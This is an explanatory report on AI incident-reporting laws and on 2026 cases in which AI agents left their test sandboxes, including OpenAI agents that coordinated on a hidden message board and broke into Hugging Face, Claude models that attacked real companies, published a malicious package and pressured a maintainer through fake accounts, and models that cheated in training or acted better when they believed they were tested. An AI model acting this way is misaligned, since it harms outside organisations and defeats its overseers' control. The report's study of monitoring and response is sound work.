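New York enacted its own law, the RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois followed with SB 315 in mid-2026. In the EU, a code of practice explains how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services. Most of the details below come from a comparison by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

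| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Cal OES, or for urgent cases a suitable authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same four kinds of incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority | 1 January 2027 |
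| Illinois, SB 315 | The same four kinds of incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency agency and attorney general, or a suitable authority | 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | European AI Office | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | | |
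| | A death | 10 days | | |
| | Serious harm to people's health or fundamental rights, or to property or the environment | 15 days | | |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities | Originally 2 August 2026; main high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

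The EU code would cover much more of the hospital case than SB 53 does, assuming the developer has signed it and plans to release the model in Europe. The original break-in would probably require a report within two days if the authorities regard the hospital as critical infrastructure. The theft of weights would require one within five days, even if nobody was hurt. A single death could also require a report, whereas California's definition of a catastrophe starts at 51 casualties.

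European reports must also be far more informative. A signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves an incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause and list corrective measures. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, adds that the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company's lawyers to delay reporting.

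New York's shorter deadline has limited effect because it applies to the same narrow set of incidents. A company that decides the hospital break-in is not a critical safety incident has no deadline for reporting it in either state. The standard of proof may matter more, because New York's deadline is tied to a "reasonable belief", so a company there should find it harder to delay the report until its investigation is complete.

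The start date of Article 73 is confusing. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A duty to report incidents with high-risk systems is of doubtful use until the rules for those systems apply.

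According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the same reform makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems built into very large platforms or search engines. The office will also receive some serious incident reports directly. A company with both a model and a chatbot should therefore have fewer regulators to brief during an emergency.

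Financial companies already have to report major computer failures under another EU law. To avoid duplicate reports, they would report an AI incident under Article 73 only if it affected fundamental rights, for example through discriminatory loan decisions, as A&O Shearman explains.

### What an incident plan has to do

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined. This gives well-meaning companies a reason to be careful, but it also gives cynical ones a reason to write vague commitments, because it is harder to show that a company broke a promise to "respond promptly" than a promise to disable a model within an hour.

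SB 53 doesn't require companies to have a kill switch. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made developers disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final version omits this requirement. SB 53 also doesn't require companies to run drills or measure how quickly they can act.

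Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out how companies divide the work. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It distinguishes three activities that people often confuse:

| Activity | When it happens | Who is involved | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
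| Information sharing | Continuously, before and after incidents | Developers, researchers and governments, in all directions | Learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After an event that meets a set definition | The company informs an authority | Oversight |
| Incident response | As soon as someone identifies an incident | The company's technical, legal and security teams, with outside help if necessary | Containment and repair |

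A company can do one of these well and another badly. For example, Anthropic closed the accounts of the hackers who used Claude in 2025 but published too little technical detail to help other companies search their own networks.

To prepare for incidents, the Forum recommends playbooks, rehearsed procedures for escalating decisions to senior staff, and agreements made with outside experts before an emergency. Besides the incident commander in the Coalition for Secure AI's framework, a frontier developer needs someone with the authority to decide whether an incident must be reported. It also needs a record of when it first suspected the incident.

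The deadlines make this urgent. Suppose the hospital break-in happens in 2027, a patient dies and others are still in danger. The three state laws give the company 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. It may also have to report to the AI Office within two days, to New York and Illinois within three, and to California within 15. Staff would have to write most of these reports while trying to contain the model.

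The Forum warns that a short deadline produces unreliable reports if it assumes the company already knows what caused the incident. This is a sensible reason not to demand a full analysis within days, but a weak argument against early notice. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notification during the emergency and a thorough report afterwards, which is roughly how the EU code works.

### Near misses

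A deeper disagreement concerns events that cause no harm. The Forum wants legal duties to cover precisely defined incidents and thinks companies should usually share near misses voluntarily. It argues that a broad duty would make serious cases hard to spot among trivial ones, and that companies would share less with one another if sharing could trigger a legal duty to report.

Since March 2025 the Forum's members have had an agreement of this kind. It covers vulnerabilities such as ways of bypassing a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal models, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies but does not describe them, so outsiders cannot check the claim. So far the companies share only with one another, although the Forum is exploring ways to include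 governments.

The fear of too many reports seems exaggerated for frontier models because they have so few developers. If ten companies each reported three near misses a week, a state would receive 1,560 reports a year. US vehicle-safety investigators reviewed 2,759 reports in a single case, about Cruise.

The worry that companies would share less is more persuasive, since an engineer who describes a problem to a competitor should not have to wonder whether a regulator will use it in court. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies combine and anonymise their reports of minor events and send them at regular intervals. A state could also promise not to penalise a company for a near miss it reported promptly. These measures would give the government some information that now stays inside the industry.

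Voluntary sharing is also more limited than a legal duty because companies can leave out whatever is most embarrassing, and those that reveal the most may attract the most criticism. OpenAI faced an investigation after it published an account of the July break-in, while a company that had kept a similar incident quiet would not have faced one.

### Evidence that a plan works

A published plan is weak evidence that a company can carry it out. Cruise had a playbook, but staff had abandoned it because it took too much work. Regular rehearsals would probably have exposed this problem.

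From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer there to hire an independent auditor each year to examine whether it has followed its own framework. METR points out that the audit covers procedure and does not test whether the models are safe. An auditor could confirm that the company has an incident team and a list of telephone numbers without checking whether anyone answers at night.

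A useful drill would measure the same things a company would measure in a real incident. The organisers could plant a harmless fault in a test copy of the system without telling the staff on duty, and record when someone noticed it, when someone with authority decided to act and when the faulty behaviour stopped. They should repeat the exercise at night and with the incident commander absent. If the company published the times, customers could compare them with other companies' times, although companies would then have an incentive to choose easy drills.

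Evidence from real incidents is often incomplete because nobody has to preserve it. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that the state laws require a report but do not specify what investigation must follow or which evidence the developer must keep. SB 53 requires a developer to keep unredacted copies of its published safety documents for five years, but it has no similar rule for the logs that would show what a model did.

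This gap matters more for a model than for a robotaxi, which records its own crashes. After an incident with a model, the important evidence may be a record of its actions, its instructions and the exact version running. A company that deletes logs after 30 days and discovers an incident 45 days after it happened has already lost some of that evidence. Short retention protects users' privacy, so a reasonable compromise would be to preserve the relevant records as soon as anyone suspects an incident.

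### Warnings from employees

Employees may know about an incident that their company has chosen not to report. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk.

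Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and show the reports to the company's directors at least once a quarter, excluding any director accused in them. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the warning contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the warning. This demanding standard is probably the strongest part of the law for employees.

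The protection covers only a small group, however. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The special rules do not cover an engineer in another department who notices a danger. General California law protects such an engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53, but many dangerous events do not breach it. An employee who knew about the hospital break-in would have to argue that it revealed a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

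Illinois's law goes somewhat further, barring retaliation for a good-faith disclosure of any violation. It does not list who may receive the disclosure, so METR thinks it may protect someone who talks to the press. In Europe, people can report to the AI Office through an online tool, and workers with contracts under EU law have enforceable protection against retaliation.

### Reports from outsiders

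Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal through which anyone can report a critical safety incident to California. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. Outsiders will also struggle to explain why an incident qualifies, since they rarely know whether a model deceived its developer or escaped its control. In July, for example, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its own agents were responsible.

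People who find a fault before it hurts anyone have even less use for the portal, because a fault is not yet an incident. They can use flaw disclosure, a computer security practice in which a researcher privately tells a company about a weakness and gives it time to fix the problem before publishing. Some companies pay for such reports through bug bounties. SB 53 helps only slightly, because developers releasing a new frontier model must give people a way to contact them but do not have to investigate or reply.

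Reporting flaws is harder with AI models than with ordinary software. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may work on several others, so a researcher has to find the right contact at each company. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets its members share such discoveries, but a developer outside the Forum may not hear of them. Researchers may also break a service's terms by testing it and lose their accounts. A company that wants reports should promise in writing not to ban or sue people who test its models in good faith.

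Bug bounties are also biased, because companies decide what they will pay for. They suit clear security failures, such as a prompt that makes a model reveal how to produce a toxin. A bounty limited to security would have done little about GPT-4o's flattery, which no attacker caused and which became worrying only as a pattern over many conversations. The EU code is broader and requires signatories to tell users, and businesses that build on their models, how to report serious incidents.

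### What incident databases can count

Public databases collect known AI incidents, mostly from news reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one, the AI Incidents Monitor, and A&O Shearman notes that the EU intends to align its own monitoring with it. A company deciding which failures to rehearse can use these databases to see what kinds have happened.

A database of publicly known incidents cannot show how often failures happen. Brennen's 169 incidents between 1988 and 2021 average about five a year, which must be a tiny part of the true number. A rise in the yearly total may also reflect greater interest from journalists. If 1,000 incidents happen every year and newspapers report 5% of them in one year and 10% in the next, the database gains 50 entries in the first year and 100 in the second, even though the number of incidents stays the same.

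The entries also differ in scale. A database might list a vehicle dragging one pedestrian as one incident and an insurer's use of an algorithm on thousands of patients as another, so counting entries would give them the same weight. To calculate a rate, researchers need to know how much people use each system, just as vehicle-safety regulators need to know how many miles a fleet has driven.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two databases. Suppose one database has 200 incidents from a given year, another has 150, and 60 appear in both. The second database contains 30% of the incidents in the first (60 out of 200). If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the true total is about 500. This works only if the databases are independent. If both rely on the same newspapers, they will overlap more. An overlap of 120 would give an estimate of 250, even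 if the true total were much higher.

Comparing public lists cannot reveal incidents that only a company knows about. Mandatory reports could fill part of that gap, but California's first totals will cover only critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. A total of zero in January 2027 could mean either that the year was safe or that companies judged every incident to be below the reporting threshold.

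## AI agents that left their test environments: the laboratories' response in 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California's emergency office decided that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in, so most of what outsiders know comes from accounts the companies chose to publish. The break-in led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three other organisations. Also in July, a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the open internet during a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models.

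All these incidents happened during tests of hacking ability. The tester gives the model a target to break into and removes some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to find out how much the model can do. Such tests normally run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. They are safe only if the sandbox contains the model or somebody is watching closely enough to stop the model if it gets out.

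### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the main events to the minute. The company's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking exercises. Some used a shared software service in the test environment to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, then looked for the answers on Hugging Face. Two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (METR, 2026). The agents obtained passwords, some private data and private code.

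| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw examples of both |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's internal network | On-call staff traced the scan to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | OpenAI found signs of a takeover, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
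| 8 July | Reached the internet again | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | – | OpenAI announced its part in the incident |

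OpenAI's staff noticed parts of the problem three times before the break-in and underestimated it each time. The leaders who handled the July outage either did not know about the agents' messages or did not understand what they meant, although another team had seen some of them in May.

The repair in early July closed the routes the agents had used but did not address why they were looking for a way onto the internet. The tests restarted on 7 July, and within about a day agents had found another. Rebuilding the service also deleted the old messages, but nobody could undo the training the model had done while the message board existed.

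Much of this is easier to see in hindsight, since one agent leaving a note for another does not look like the start of an attack on a different company. By 5 July, however, responders had found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of a shared service, and they revoked the agents' credentials. That seems enough reason to have kept the hacking tests off until somebody could explain the behaviour.

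Hugging Face contained the attack on its systems before OpenAI realised it was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later the two companies compared the stolen credentials and found that they were probably investigating the same incident.

The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network. In the five and a half hours before staff began stopping the tests, the agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the family of models in the tests, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version, which had been running with little traffic. A company needs a reliable list of where a model's copies are to shut them all down.

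### Three break-ins in Anthropic's records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day, after finding the first suspicious records. It had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, along with Irregular, the outside company whose test environment was involved, and published its findings on 30 July.

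The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic took roughly 12 to 16 weeks to detect it. The instructions had told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, it did. The three cases went differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for an invented company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four separate runs it attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
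- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to go further into its systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

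Anthropic had been reviewing only a sample of the records from most of its tests, which is a poor way to find something that happened in six of 141,006 runs. A random check of 1% of the runs would have about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a check of 10% would have a 47% chance. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything, and they might never have learned of the break-ins without the review. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on 30 July.

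### The UK test with Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for its July test. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It reported the incident on 4 August, at most five weeks after it happened, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic does not say when the institute noticed or stopped the behaviour, so this case can't be compared properly with the others.

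According to OpenAI, its model GPT-5.6 Sol also took two unsanctioned actions in the institute's tests. It reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public, and it tried and failed to open part of its test environment to the internet. The token's reuse suggests that one escape can make the next one easier, because agents leave things behind that other agents can find.

### How the delays compare

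On 20 September another of OpenAI's research models found a gap in its network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

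| Incident | Start to detection | Detection to stop | Detection to notifying those affected | Detection to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 8 days | 5½ hours to begin stopping the tests | 1 day | 2 days |
| Anthropic's three incidents | 12–16 weeks for the earliest | Same day | 4 days | 7 days |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Up to 15 minutes | About 2½ hours | Unclear | 5 days |

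The eight-day delay runs from the first break-in at Hugging Face. Counted from 26 May, when agents first reached the internet without permission, it was 54 days. Even on the shorter count, detection took about 97% of the time from the start of the break-in to the stop, so a faster kill switch would have made little difference in July. In September, detection took at most a tenth of the time, and the failed shutdown accounted for nearly all the rest.

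If the September alert counted as severe, the run should have ended about two hours earlier under OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm. In August the company had been working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds, but the September run continued even though somebody had responded.

Detection appears to have improved, but the evidence is a single incident that OpenAI caught. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that Transluce, an independent research group, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about it. If the attempt happened and OpenAI missed it, the 15-minute figure overstates how well the company detects such incidents.

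Some affected organisations found out much later than Hugging Face did. In June an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, but the authorities didn't learn of it until September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. The delay still matters because an organisation that doesn't know about a break-in can't replace its passwords or check what else the intruder changed.

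### Repairs, and help for those affected

Both companies changed how they run tests. OpenAI removed the shared service that its agents had misused, put stronger barriers around risky work and extended its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. OpenAI had similar monitors before the incident but did not run them on these tests. According to OpenAI's later analysis, the current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

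OpenAI's revised response plan is also meant to specify when staff must pass on a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve a restart. These rules address what went wrong in May and June more directly than any new barrier does.

Anthropic now has software that blocks agents' escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also asked every outside group that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to follow the same rules. Testers should check the sandbox before each evaluation and confirm that the exercise can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when it can't. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone has misconfigured the network. In that case, the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false and may mislead the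 model about what is real.

Affected people and organisations mostly received information and technical help. According to OpenAI (2026), it helped Hugging Face investigate and gave that company's security team access to models for defensive work. OpenAI also told the maker of the shared service about the weaknesses its agents had found. Anthropic said it was working with the two organisations it had reached to repair the damage. Neither company's reports mention compensation. A large technology company may care more about a quick and complete account than about money, but a smaller victim would have to pay someone to clean up its systems.

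### OpenAI's two pauses in training

OpenAI paused some of its work twice:

| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and some use of frontier models in research | Training, evaluation and any use of the most capable models with tools |
| How long | Two weeks from late July, though the largest planned run was still on hold a month later | No end date announced |
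| Condition for resuming | Each piece of work had to meet new rules on isolation and monitoring | OpenAI had to confirm the fix and carry out further adversarial tests |
| Announced | 18 August, after the two weeks were over | 25 September |

In explaining the first pause, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). It also pointed to Astra, an unreleased model that might pose a critical hacking risk under OpenAI's safety policy, which required a pause in development at that level of risk. But OpenAI dates its decision about Astra to 7 August, at least a week after the pause began. Early evidence about Astra may have contributed, but the Hugging Face incident seems the more likely trigger.

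OpenAI resumed work in stages, moving safety research to the new environments first. A significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting in mid-August. As an additional condition of the second pause, OpenAI would not continue training the model involved in the September incident. It planned instead to start a new training run with changes intended to make the model better behaved.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the first pause a positive sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that what matters is whether laboratories take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not the length of a delay. The first pause was too short by that test, because a model got out again within weeks. But it did achieve something, since the agents in July had gone unnoticed for days and reached dozens of another company's servers,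 while in September OpenAI reported one agent that queried a chatbot for less than three hours.

Anthropic paused as well. It stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. By the end of August, most of the training had resumed, but some tasks were still awaiting human review. A commentator known as Roon welcomed the two companies' pauses but suggested they act "proactively" next time, before agents get out of control (Fortune, 2026).

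Both companies set their own conditions and decided when they had met them, as they had when they ran the tests that failed.

### Tens of thousands of episodes

On 26 September Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The figure comes from unnamed sources and covers any case in which a model took a step that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, such as escaping a sandbox, hijacking a website, setting up a message board or trying to avoid monitoring. It includes failed attempts and some exercises in which testers were trying to make the model misbehave. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm.

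Few of them would therefore count as AI incidents. Failed attempts to leave a sandbox are still worth recording, because OpenAI's agents tried and failed in May before they succeeded.

The number of escapes a company reports depends heavily on what it counts as one. Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, which Anthropic designed so that the model could not finish the task any other way. At that rate, the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July would have included about 2,100 attempts. Anthropic found six runs that reached an outside organisation's systems. Ordinary tests should produce far fewer attempts than tests designed to provoke them, but the gap shows how a company could truthfully report either a handful of cases or thousands, depending on whether it counts attempts or only runs that reach outside systems.

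Laboratories also run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many episodes. Mills's sources didn't give the figures outsiders would need to judge whether the problem is growing: the number of runs, the share in which the model tried something forbidden, the share in which it succeeded, and how many successes affected somebody outside the company.

### Faulty tests or faulty models

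In July Anthropic described its three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. On this reading, the testers left a way out of the test environment, told Claude that there was none, and asked it to break into systems.

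OpenAI's tests had faults too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have been impossible. These made up 22% of the exercises but 93% of those the agents discussed on their message board. The company also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when given the instructions and harness that ChatGPT uses.

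A faulty test explains how a model could reach real systems, but not why it continued once it had reason to think they were real. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and continued anyway. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was not on the real internet, partly because the computer's clock showed the year 2026. The internal research model faced a similar situation and stopped. Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from these three cases, which were not a controlled comparison.

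OpenAI's agents also behaved differently from one another in the same environment, which made an attack possible and tempting but did not force one. Some refused to join the attack, and one called the others' actions "clearly unethical". Another agent doubted that it had permission, waited, and went ahead after a different agent posted "GO".

The companies' own research suggests that training contributed to the incidents. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models for cheating, and that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment became more common during one of the model's training runs. Anthropic tested the effect of such training by deliberately training a model on 80 sets of tasks on which it could cheat. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems, while the same model without the extra training misbehaved less.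 Because another AI simulated the results of every action, the experiment shows that such training can lead to this behaviour but doesn't prove that it caused the real incidents.

The UK test is the hardest to blame on a misconfigured network because the institute had intentionally turned on internet access. When the institute replayed the scenario and told Claude that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. When asked separately, Claude often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear when they don't think they are being tested.

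By 31 August Anthropic still blamed poor operational security, but it now also faulted the models for explaining away evidence that the systems were real and for being willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. This explanation is better than its earlier one, because removing either the open route or the models' willingness to use it would probably have prevented most of the damage.

The remedies protect different people. A laboratory can seal its sandbox in days or weeks, but it cannot seal the open internet, where customers use agents. Those customers depend on the model's restraint and the product's safeguards. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is encouraging, but it would not be enough by itself at this scale. If one run in 100 attacked something before the reduction, half a million runs would still produce 50 attacks after it.

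### Criticism of the companies' disclosure

OpenAI announced its part in the July break-in two days after the first alert, far sooner than California's 15-day deadline would have required. The announcement left out a great deal, and within three days AI executives publicly demanded more information. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions and said the company was still investigating (Fortune (2026)). In response to the criticism, OpenAI promised a technical report once it finished its review.

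Hugging Face published a 23-page account in late July, and OpenAI published seven bullet points alongside it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's full report followed on 26 August, 36 days after the first announcement, and included its own staff's missed warnings. This publication pace was defensible and roughly what Arnold and Llerena recommend.

OpenAI's response is harder to defend for the incidents it did not announce. On 4 September researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German website about software. The next day the company acknowledged not disclosing the episode and promised rules for reporting misbehaviour by its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Later that month it emerged that its agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users online.

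In July OpenAI said it was finding only "a small number of cases" in which models used other people's exposed credentials. By late September, Kahn reports, it had acknowledged dozens more incidents of unauthorised activity. The July statement may have been accurate at the time, because the review was still under way. Sam Altman admitted that the review had "not been as fast as we would have liked" and said the break-in at Hugging Face remained the most severe case the company had found.

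Anthropic promised to release one lightly edited transcript and withheld the others to protect the organisations affected. As a partial substitute, it was arranging for METR to review the incidents with access to all the transcripts. OpenAI had already given METR and Redwood Research enough data to publish their own findings on the same day as OpenAI's report.

The US Senate opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony about the break-in and similar risks at other companies. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from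 Anthropic executives, and Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be costly and could force changes to its models (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

The commission is relying on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. That power suits cases where a company overstated its safeguards to customers or exposed their private images. It fits the break-in at Hugging Face less well, because the main victim was another company and the model responsible was never for sale.

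## Withdrawing a deployed model at government order: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within five hours, Anthropic had withdrawn both from all customers worldwide. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and it was then unavailable for about 18 days. The government left Anthropic much less choice than it had a month later, when it and OpenAI decided for themselves when to pause work after their agents escaped.

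### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released the models on 9 June and described them in its launch announcement as one underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but if its classifiers detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 lacked the safeguards against hacking. Only a small group of security organisations and infrastructure companies could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to find and repair weaknesses in important software.

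Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and then told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

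Accounts of what happened on Friday morning differ. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not explain. Herrera and Nolan report that officials would also have accepted a fix for the jailbreak, but 90 minutes is very little time to build and test one.

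The evening is better documented. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the order arrived. IsDown, a service that copies companies' outage notices, preserved two notices from that night, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). In a post with the same title as Anthropic's statement, Willison (2026) logged the result of calling Fable 5 about once a minute until it stopped responding.

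| Eastern time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes, by the company source's account |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written order |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic announces on its status page that it has suspended both models |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison can still use Fable 5 through Anthropic's website and its programming agent |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
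| 9:57 p.m. | Fable 5 still answers Willison's script |
| 9:59 p.m. | Willison's script gets an error |

For Willison at least, the shutdown therefore took 4 hours and 38 minutes from the written order. Some users kept access for more than an hour after Anthropic announced the suspension, which looks like a delay in carrying it out rather than an exemption. The vetted users of Mythos 5 also lost access.

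### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to the models. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a Canadian visiting Texas as well as one in Toronto, and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

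The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A company can estimate a user's location from their internet address, as X did when it blocked some of Grok's image editing by country, but the address doesn't reveal citizenship. Many requests also reach the model through other companies' software, so Anthropic may not know who the user is. Even a check that stopped 99.9% of foreigners would have been risky. If 100 million tried to use the model, 100,000 would get through, each a possible violation.

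Anthropic could remove Fable 5 from its own website, apps and programming interface, but it also sold the model through other companies, which had to act too. GitHub, a platform for software developers, suspended the model across all versions of its Copilot assistant the same day and kept the older Claude models available (GitHub, 2026). Vercel, which gives developers access to many companies' models, suspended Fable 5 for all users and wrote in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when access would return.

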